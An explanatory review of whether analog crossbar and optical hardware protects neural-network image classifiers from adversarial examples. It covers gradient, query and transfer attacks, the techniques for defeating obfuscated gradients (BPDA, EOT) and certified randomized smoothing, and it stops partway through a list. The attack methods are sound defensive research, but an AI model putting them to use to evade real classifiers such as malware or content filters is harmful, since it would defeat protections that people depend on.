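# Can analog and optical hardware make neural networks robust to adversarial attacks?

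## Adversarial attacks, analog hardware and the claim that the hardware protects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy that looks the same to a person. This matters wherever people have a reason to fool a model, for instance to get an image past an automated content filter.

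Nearly all neural networks run on digital chips. Anyone who has the weights of such a network can calculate how each pixel affects the output, and attackers use that calculation to build most adversarial examples. Some researchers build analog or optical hardware, which does part of the network's arithmetic with electric currents through a grid of memory devices or with scattered light. They build it mainly to save energy and time, but some also claim that it makes networks resistant to adversarial examples, because an attacker can no longer do the calculation properly.

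### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for a classifier that scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. If the classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example for x is any valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, and they tend to write the budget as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on that scale.

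This definition does not involve gradients or the attacker's knowledge. For a fixed classifier and budget, an adversarial example for x either exists or does not, regardless of whether anyone can find it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes are enough using a model that only multiplies its n input values by weights and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of input values, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, since their expected effect on the sum is zero, so the attacker needs to know which way to move each value.

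For a deep network the direction comes from the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, c) is the quantity that training makes small. It is high when a model with weights θ gives the correct class c a low probability for the image x. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, works backwards from the loss through the layers by the chain rule and yields the derivative with respect to every weight. The same backward pass can continue down to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack:

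x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, c))

The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.25, this one step made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

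xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, c))]

The symbol Π stands for the projection. After each step, the attacker moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the whole run several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered closely. They conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Hardware defences are relevant here because the conjecture assumes that the attacker has the right gradients.

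Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training, the main defence in software, its usual form. The trainer looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, c) ]

where δ is a change within the budget and E is the average over the training data. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights and then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. This is expensive, because every training step contains an attack. It also leaves plenty of errors. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. Still, Croce and Hein counted adversarial training three years later among the few approaches that nobody had defeated, which makes it the natural thing to compare a hardware defence with.

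The 46% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak or badly tuned attack gives a high robust accuracy even for a fragile model, and a better attack can only lower it.

### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can run PGD on it directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of an online image-recognition service. In a transfer attack, which needs even less contact with the target, the attacker builds adversarial examples on another model, perhaps one trained on similar data or on the target's own outputs, and then uses them against the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence and can occur in any of these settings.

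*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguished three kinds of black-box attacker: one with a limited number of queries, one who sees only the top few scores, and one who sees only labels. The paper tested attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and the aim of forcing a particular wrong label. When the attacker could see all the class probabilities, the attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top label, they still succeeded on 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

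Their method, NES (after natural evolution strategies), estimates the gradient from queries. The attacker adds random noise vectors δᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, to the image, reads off the loss each time, and averages:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/σn) · Σᵢ δᵢ L(x + σδᵢ)

The average gives more weight to noise directions that raise the loss. The attacker then takes PGD steps using the estimate instead of the true gradient. The bandits attack refines NES by reusing information from earlier steps and by exploiting the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients.

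Other query attacks don't use gradients. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, noticed that PGD mostly changes pixel values by the full budget, +ε or −ε. Their parsimonious attack therefore only chooses which pixel values to raise and which to lower, searching greedily over large blocks and then over smaller ones. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search. The attack shifts the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it brings the image closer to misclassification, and shrinks the squares as the search goes on. A defence that only spoils gradients should not affect Square Attack, because it never uses them.

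Croce and Hein combined several of these ideas in AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that ignores the overall scale of the model's scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a white-box attack of a different design that also targets nine classes. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was over 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. However, three of the four attacks need gradients, so only Square Attack runs unmodified on analog hardware that doesn't supply them.

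### How a crossbar and an optical processor compute

A digital processor keeps a network's weights in memory and fetches them as needed. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Silicon*, a survey of physical neural computing, point out that moving this data can take a significant fraction of both energy and running time, and that this matters most for small battery-powered devices. Most of a network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices. If the matrix is part of the physical device, the device doesn't have to fetch it from memory.

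A crossbar does this with resistive memory. It is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing, and the conductance of each device, meaning how easily current passes through it, stands for a weight. The input values arrive as voltages Vᵢ on the rows. By Ohm's law the device in row i and column j passes a current VᵢGᵢⱼ, where Gᵢⱼ is its conductance. By Kirchhoff's law the currents in a column add up, so the column delivers

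Iⱼ = Σᵢ VᵢGᵢⱼ

which is one entry of the matrix product. All the columns do this at once, in a single time step. Conductance cannot be negative, whereas weights often are. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, therefore used two devices for each weight and subtracted one current from the other.

The equation describes an ideal crossbar. In a real one, engineers cannot set a conductance exactly, which causes a write error. The conductance then fluctuates and drifts, which adds a read error. Joshi and colleagues put the combined error for existing devices at 1 to 10% of the intended value. The wires and surrounding circuits also have resistance, so the voltage that reaches a device depends on the currents in the rest of the grid. Engineers call these deviations from the exact result non-idealities. Some are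 random and change from one run to the next, while others are systematic and produce the same slightly wrong answer each time the input is repeated.

The optical processing unit (OPU), made by the French company LightOn, works with scattered light. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, describe it as a device that encodes a binary vector x in light and sends the light through a diffusive medium. The medium scatters the light in a complicated but fixed way, which amounts to multiplying x by a large matrix U of random complex numbers. A detector registers the intensity of light, which is the squared magnitude of the wave, and so the device computes

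y = |Ux|²

with the square taken entry by entry. The output has a precision of 8 bits. U can have up to a million rows and a million columns, a matrix that would take about 8 terabytes to store. Nobody chooses or trains the entries of U. The manufacturer knows their statistical distribution and not their values, and the network has to learn around them.

Backpropagation runs into trouble on both devices. To send the error signal to the layers below, the trainer needs the derivative of the device's output with respect to its input. For the OPU that derivative is

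∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = 2 · Re(s̄ᵢUᵢⱼ), with sᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼxⱼ

where Re takes the real part and the bar marks the complex conjugate. The trainer would have to know the entries of U and also the phase of each sᵢ, which the detector does not record. The step that turns the input into zeros and ones makes matters worse, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. In an ideal crossbar the derivative is simply Gᵢⱼ. In a real one the output depends on all the voltages, conductances and stray resistances together, and no simple formula covers it. Crossbars built for running finished networks also have no circuitry for a backward pass.

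Engineers can get around this, according to Fischer and colleagues, by training a digital copy of the device and transferring the weights, by training only an ordinary layer that reads the device's output, or by using update rules that work from physical measurements on the device. An attacker faces nearly the same problem as the trainer, since a gradient for the pixels also has to pass through the device. The attacker can use several of these workarounds too.

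### The claim and its three mechanisms

Two groups made the claim most directly. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, made it for crossbars of non-volatile memory (NVM), which keeps its contents without power, and Cappelli and colleagues made it for the OPU. Between them they appeal to three mechanisms, each of which should work against different attackers.

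The main argument for the OPU is that some of its parameters are hidden. Cappelli and colleagues call this parameter obfuscation. One layer's weight matrix, U, exists only in a scattering medium, so an intruder who copies every file on the host computer still does not have it. They accept that someone with direct access to the device can estimate U with effort, and that secrecy cannot explain resistance to query or transfer attacks, neither of which needs the weights. A crossbar hides much less. Its intended weights are usually stored in an ordinary file and only the deviations from them are unknown, so an attacker who has the file can already compute an approximate gradient.

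The argument that crossbars protect a network is based mainly on their physical noise and errors. Roy and colleagues reason that these errors alter the values inside the network at every layer, that an outsider cannot easily observe or model the errors, and that manufacturers may not disclose the underlying technology. An attacker who works on an exact digital copy therefore tunes the adversarial input to a slightly different function from the one the chip computes. This protection depends on the attacker using a copy that lacks the chip's errors, so Roy and colleagues also consider a hardware-in-the-loop attack, in which the attacker runs the analog hardware, or a model of it, while building the adversarial input.

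The OPU blocks backpropagation, so the layers below it have to be trained without exact gradients. Cappelli and colleagues train them with a synthetic gradient, a random projection of the error at the network's output, using a method adapted from direct feedback alignment (DFA). They suggest that the network learns different internal features than it would with backpropagation, and that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network therefore transfer poorly to it. If that is right, the benefit does not require optics, since anyone can apply the training rule on a standard processor. Noise is also easy to add in software, so of the three mechanisms only hidden parameters depend on physical hardware.

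All three raise the question of whether the hardware removes adversarial examples or makes them harder to find. Hiding U cannot remove any, because the network computes the same function whether or not the attacker knows the matrix. Physical errors and a different training rule do change the function, so they could remove some adversarial examples, but they could also create others, and only experiments can show which happens. Making adversarial examples harder to find may still be useful in practice, but an attacker can get past this protection by making more queries, spending time on the device or building an imitation of it. Robust accuracy measured against an attacker who does none of these things is therefore a poor guide to how the network would perform against one who does.

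## Why a hidden gradient is not the same as a robust model

Robustness is a property of the function a network computes, whereas a gradient is only a tool attackers use to search for adversarial examples. A defence that spoils the gradient can make the search fail without removing any adversarial examples.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this gap a name and a formula. The true adversarial risk R of a model is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise, its average loss when each image has undergone the worst allowed change. Nobody can compute R exactly for a large network, so researchers run some attack A, which returns one image A(x) within the budget, and report

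R̂(θ, A) = E[ L(θ, A(x), c) ]

R̂ is never larger than R, because A(x) can do no more damage than the worst allowed change. Uesato and colleagues call the difference R − R̂ the model's obscurity to the attack A. A low measured risk can mean that the model has few adversarial examples or that A is bad at finding them, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that had won a competition, in which a second neural network, a denoiser, cleans up each image before it reaches the classifier. When they built adversarial examples on the classifier alone and fed them to the defended system, it labelled 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly at a budget of 2/255. When they ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, it labelled none correctly. The denoiser was fully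 differentiable, so its gradient was not hidden, and accuracy was 75% in the first test because the attack left the denoiser out. An attacker who uses a digital copy of an analog network that omits the chip's errors also leaves out part of the system.

### A worked example with three inputs

Take a classifier that computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃

and outputs class A if the score is above zero and class B otherwise. At x = (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) the score is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.5, so the output is A, which we take to be correct. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. The gradient of the score is (2, −1, 3), so the attacker lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third. Using the full budget lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. The new input is x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), its score is −0.1, and the classifier outputs B. An adversarial example exists.

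Suppose the defender rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before computing the score. Rounding is a staircase function. Its derivative is zero on the flat parts and does not exist at the jumps, so by the chain rule the gradient that reaches the inputs is (0, 0, 0). PGD moves each input by α times the sign of its gradient, so it does not move the inputs at all. Random starting points hardly help, because a random point within the budget rounds to a misclassified one only about once in 73 tries. With thousands of inputs and a similar margin, the chance is practically zero. But x′ consists of multiples of 0.05, so rounding does not change it and its score is still −0.1. Someone who tested the classifier with PGD alone would miss this and conclude that it withstands the attack.

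To find x′, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass, which computes the score. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker treats the rounding as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1. The gradient is then (2, −1, 3) again, and two steps of 0.05 take the score from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to −0.1. Smaller steps also work. The score doesn't change until some input crosses a rounding boundary, but the substitute gradient keeps pointing in the same direction until then.

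Rounding shifts each input by at most 0.025 and therefore the score by at most 0.15. This can make the classifier slightly more robust for some inputs near the boundary and slightly less robust for others, but the effect has nothing to do with the zero gradient.

### How the defences of 2018 fell

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that published defences often made this mistake. It examined nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without proof, all accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless. The new attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partially, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

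Hidden gradients fall into three types, according to their cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because the arithmetic loses precision. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence uses random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. The derivative is then a product of many factors, and it shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

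Shattering can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained on voting data were often so confident that their two outputs were exactly 1 and 0. The gradient for the input was then zero in the computer's finite-precision arithmetic. A modified loss function solved the problem.

For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which generalises the trick in the worked example. The attacker picks a smooth function g whose output is close to that of the layer that shatters the gradients. Each attack step runs the network forwards with the real layer, runs backpropagation with the derivative of g at that layer, and then updates the image as PGD would. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The real layer has to stay in the forward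 pass. When Athalye and colleagues used g in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

Of the defences Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested, thermometer encoding is the closest to optical hardware. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each hard threshold with a ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

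For stochastic gradients they used expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is the random operation, for instance a random resizing, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all its possible outcomes. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇ₓE[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓL(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(tᵢ(x))

At each step the attacker draws k fresh random operations, computes a gradient for each, averages them and moves the image once.

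Averaging repeated runs can reveal the sign of a gradient component hidden by noise. Suppose the component's mean is a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, and the noise is independent from run to run and follows a bell curve. A single run then gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging k runs shrinks the noise by a factor of √k, so the sign is right 84% of the time with 100 runs and about 98% with 400. If the mean were only a hundredth of the standard deviation, the attacker would need 40,000 runs to reach 98%.

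Real defences took far less work to break. Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero on every run. The paper that introduced it tested it only with an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients per step, fixed a numerical error caused by dividing by numbers close to zero, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

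The random padding defence resizes each ImageNet image by a random amount and pads it with a random margin of zeros. The strongest attack in the paper that proposed it used a small fixed set of padding patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. The paper described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT with fresh patterns at every step reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Uesato and colleagues attacked the same defence with just one fresh pattern per step, so the averaging happened across steps, and reduced accuracy to about 1%.

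Reparameterization deals with gradients that vanish or explode. It applies when a defence first runs a long optimisation g, which replaces the image with a similar one from some restricted set, and then classifies the result. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces only images which g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z instead of the pixels, and the gradient never has to pass through g. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this with Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generated images, so even a perfect version of the defence would have passed them on to the classifier. The actual defence finds the nearest image only imperfectly, and it changed these examples enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. A second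 attack, with BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, the only partial result among the seven.

The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradents both used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what was originally claimed. Uesato and colleagues also tested adversarial training with SPSA, an attack that, like NES, estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Their adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. If the network's robustness to PGD had come from obfuscated gradients, its accuracy should have been noticeably lower against SPSA. By contrast, PixelDefend, a defence that had classified 75% of images correctly under the strongest attack in its original evaluation, fell to 10% under SPSA.

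### Binarization, device noise and unknown weights

Binarization, which turns values into zeros and ones before they enter the optical processing unit (OPU), is rounding with only two levels. An attacker can apply BPDA to it directly, keeping the real threshold in the forward pass and substituting a ramp or the identity in the backward pass, much as with thermometer encoding. A two-level threshold is coarser than rounding to 0.05, so the substitute is less accurate and the attack may need more iterations. The attacker can treat the rounding of the OPU's output to 8 bits the same way.

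Device noise makes gradients random, but EOT handles this if the attacker can run the device or simulate its noise. An attacker with access to the chip can run the same image several times and average the gradients. Since the chip has no backward pass, this attacker also needs BPDA, using the chip for the forward pass and the stored digital weights for the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner combined the two methods against defences that were both random and non-differentiable, including one that rebuilds each image from patches of clean images, and reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to 0%.

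An attacker without the chip has to work from a model of its noise, but that model need not be exact. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) first demonstrated EOT on solid objects, for which nobody can write down the true distribution of lighting, viewpoint and camera noise. The researchers approximated it roughly with simulated conditions. They designed a surface pattern for a model turtle that would, on average across those conditions, make a classifier label it a rifle, and then 3D-printed the turtle. In 100 photographs from various angles, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82% of the time and a turtle 2% of the time. A baseball made the same way was labelled an espresso 59% of the time.

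They also included printing errors in the simulation, because colours varied from one print to the next. Write errors in a crossbar are similar, since they stay fixed on one chip but vary between chips. An attacker without access to the target chip could treat its write errors as random and average over many simulated chips. Whether this works depends on how far a particular chip's errors move the network away from the average one, which can't be learned from the turtle experiment.

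EOT optimises the attack for the average outcome over the noise, but the network classifies the final image under one particular draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies defences that pass images through a randomised generative model, compared the EOT gradient with the gradient for the noise that occurred at test time and found a mean correlation of only 0.17. Noise can therefore leave some protection even against an attacker who averages properly, because no attacker can predict the next draw. Under certain conditions, random noise also allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

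BPDA needs a function g that resembles the real layer. An attacker who doesn't know the OPU's matrix U has no such function, but a crossbar's stored weights provide a rough g.

It is tempting to treat U as one more source of randomness and average over all the matrices it might be. This fails, and the formula for the OPU's derivative, ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = 2 · Re(s̄ᵢUᵢⱼ), shows why. Suppose that the entries of U are independent, with mean zero and average squared magnitude σ². In the average over all such matrices, every product of two different entries cancels, and the only term left is the one in which Uᵢⱼ meets its own conjugate. The result is

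E[∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ] = 2σ²xⱼ

which is the same for every output i. The attacker learns only that more light going in means more light coming out. To change the label, the attacker needs to know which outputs respond to which inputs, and averaging removes exactly this information. Device noise blurs one fixed function, so that averaging brings the function back into view, whereas the possible matrices are entirely different functions and the trained layers after the OPU fit just one of them.

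The attacker must therefore recover U from the device's inputs and outputs, or train a surrogate model that imitates the layer, before using BPDA. The attacker can also avoid backpropagation by using query attacks such as SPSA and Square Attack, which treat binarization, noise and hidden weights as parts of a black box.

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018), which came out in the same month as the paper on obfuscated gradients, proposed a software version of the hidden layer. It conceals a preprocessing layer with obfuscated logic and a secret key, expressly to get around the problem of obfuscated gradients. The proposal claims that approximating the hidden function is close to impossible, but it also assumes that the attacker can't query the layer without the key. An attacker would need those queries to build an approximation.

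### When it helps to raise the attacker's cost

The best argument for obfuscation is that it makes attacks take more effort. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner do not count this as robustness. They argue that if an attack succeeds equally often on two models, the models are equally robust, even if it takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other. This follows from the definition of robustness. But someone who runs an email service also wants to know whether attackers will bother, which depends on how much effort an attack takes.

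Computational difficulty alone can be enough to stop an attack, as it is in cryptography. An attacker could break most practical encryption by trying every key, but this would take far too long. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that adversarial examples can in principle be too hard to find for the same reason. Their construction starts with a classifier that has adversarial examples and attaches to each input a short digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge. The new classifier checks the signature first and refuses any input that fails. An attacker who alters the input must therefore forge a matching signature. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could do this by brute force, so the adversarial examples still exist, but no efficient algorithm can find them unless it breaks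 the signature scheme.

This result is an existence proof for specially built tasks whose inputs arrive already signed. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. They also show that a gap of this kind between efficient and unlimited attackers requires a computationally hard problem, but a scattering medium isn't guaranteed to provide one.

Making attacks modestly harder can be worthwhile in practice. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the production weights, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then developed a defence against attackers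 who do not know a small set of secrets, and Google deployed it. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. The defended model still has adversarial examples. The researchers aimed to make it robust enough that attacking it is no longer the easiest way to avoid detection, since malware authors have other ways.

Whether a hidden physical layer can play this role depends first on the kind of secret it holds. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The matrix U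 is hard to replace, because a new matrix requires a new scattering medium and the trained layers around it would need retraining from scratch. It is also poorly protected against extraction if the attacker can reach the device itself. Fresh noise meets both conditions, because each draw replaces the last.

An attacker who recovers U does that work once and can then attack as many images as they like on that device, so the protection is weakest against someone with a lasting interest in the target. Noise adds work for every image, but often only a little. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), white-box attacks on defences without randomness needed fewer than 20 iterations to reach a prediction probability of 0.8. Against Randomized Squeezing, a randomised defence, they needed 45 or 140 iterations, depending on the strength of the noise, to reach 0.6.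 Anyone with a computer can run those extra iterations. The attacks also had to make larger changes to the images, which matters more than the extra iterations because a fixed limit on the size of changes would rule some of them out.

Extra work is a greater obstacle for attackers who depend on queries. Carlini and colleagues observed that when gradient-free attacks failed, the model was most often a randomised one, although they expected such attacks to improve. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) added noise to a network's internal values and let the attacker average the results of 5 or 10 repeated queries. Averaging weakened the defence even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but did not eliminate it. If noise forced the label-only attacker of Ilyas and colleagues to repeat each query ten times, the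 median would rise from 2.7 million queries per image to 27 million.

Such query counts protect a system only if attackers can't query it freely. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed one way to restrict them in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, so the service stores each user's recent queries and measures how close each new one is to its nearest neighbours among them. If the distance falls below a threshold, set so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it, the service cancels the account, and the attacker has to pay for another one. A hidden layer would complement this defence because it pushes attackers towards queries, which the service can monitor. But the detection doesn't help if the attacker owns the device containing the chip and can query it offline.

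Neither measure stops transfer attacks, which need no gradients from the target and only one query to submit the finished adversarial example. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider these the most realistic threat, since companies guard their weights and can limit queries. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that attackers do better when the surrogate model and the target are either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks from undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 percentage points more than attacks from the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, defended surrogates did better, but by as little as 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Keeping the defence secret therefore has some value, but on these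 figures it gains the owner of a defended model a few points. The rest of the model's resistance to transfer attacks has to come from the function it computes.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) similarly argues that obscurity is acceptable as one measure among many but risky as the main one, partly because it creates a false sense of security. A hidden optical layer is therefore easier to justify as an addition to a network that already does well under a full white-box attack than as a substitute for such a network.

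Combining a hidden gradient with adversarial training is hard because the gradient is hidden from the defender too. Adversarial training needs an attack at every training step, and Uesato and colleagues point out that it would not be viable for a non-differentiable model, since gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than PGD. The owner of an OPU cannot run PGD through U any more than an intruder can. The owner could measure U and keep a digital copy for training and testing, but someone could steal that copy.

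## What random noise in a network can guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a defence backed by a mathematical proof. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't need gradients with respect to the pixels, so it can be used even on hardware whose inner workings are unknown.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

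g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + η) = c] is largest, with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is random noise. Each pixel value receives its own independent draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most likely class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that no change to x with a Euclidean length below

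R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer of g. The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The proof works because the attacker can move the image but cannot choose the noise. Changing x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f must still give the original class on much of the new one. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, its probability of giving the original class after the shift is

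Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. The proof assumes nothing about f and sets no limit on the attacker's knowledge or computing power, so obfuscated gradients play no part in it.

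### From a radius to a pixel budget

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f gives the correct class on 90% of noisy copies and one other class on the rest. Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. A change of length 0.2 could lower the 90% to 68% at worst, and a change of length 0.32 could lower it to 50%, which would tie the vote.

Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by e gives a change of length e√3,072, or about 55e. A radius of 0.32 therefore guarantees that the answer will stay the same for changes of only up to about 1.5/255 to every value. Covering the common budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, more than five times as large. The guarantee covers larger changes when fewer values are altered, up to 81/255 for a single value.

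Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is at most about 3.8σ. When σ is 0.25, that is 4.4/255 per pixel value, well below 8/255.

A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the noise hides more of the image. f must also be trained on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images would not classify the noisy copies reliably. The table below shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. The second column converts each radius for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

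| Certified Euclidean radius | Same guarantee per pixel value | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that the certified radius can grow with image resolution, because larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Goli and Farnia (2024) still consider the radii small for high-dimensional images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, they divide the pixels into groups to keep noisy images easier to recognise.

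### What analog hardware would need to inherit the proof

The theorem holds when f is itself random. The owner of a crossbar or an OPU can therefore add Gaussian noise to the image on the host computer, run the hardware as f and certify the result without knowing the matrix U. But the certificate then comes from the added noise, and a digital network could obtain one in the same way. For the device's own noise to take over this role, four conditions would have to hold:

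- The noise enters at the input, before the network does anything with the image.
- Its distribution is known and does not depend on the image.
- Every run gets a fresh draw, independent of earlier ones.
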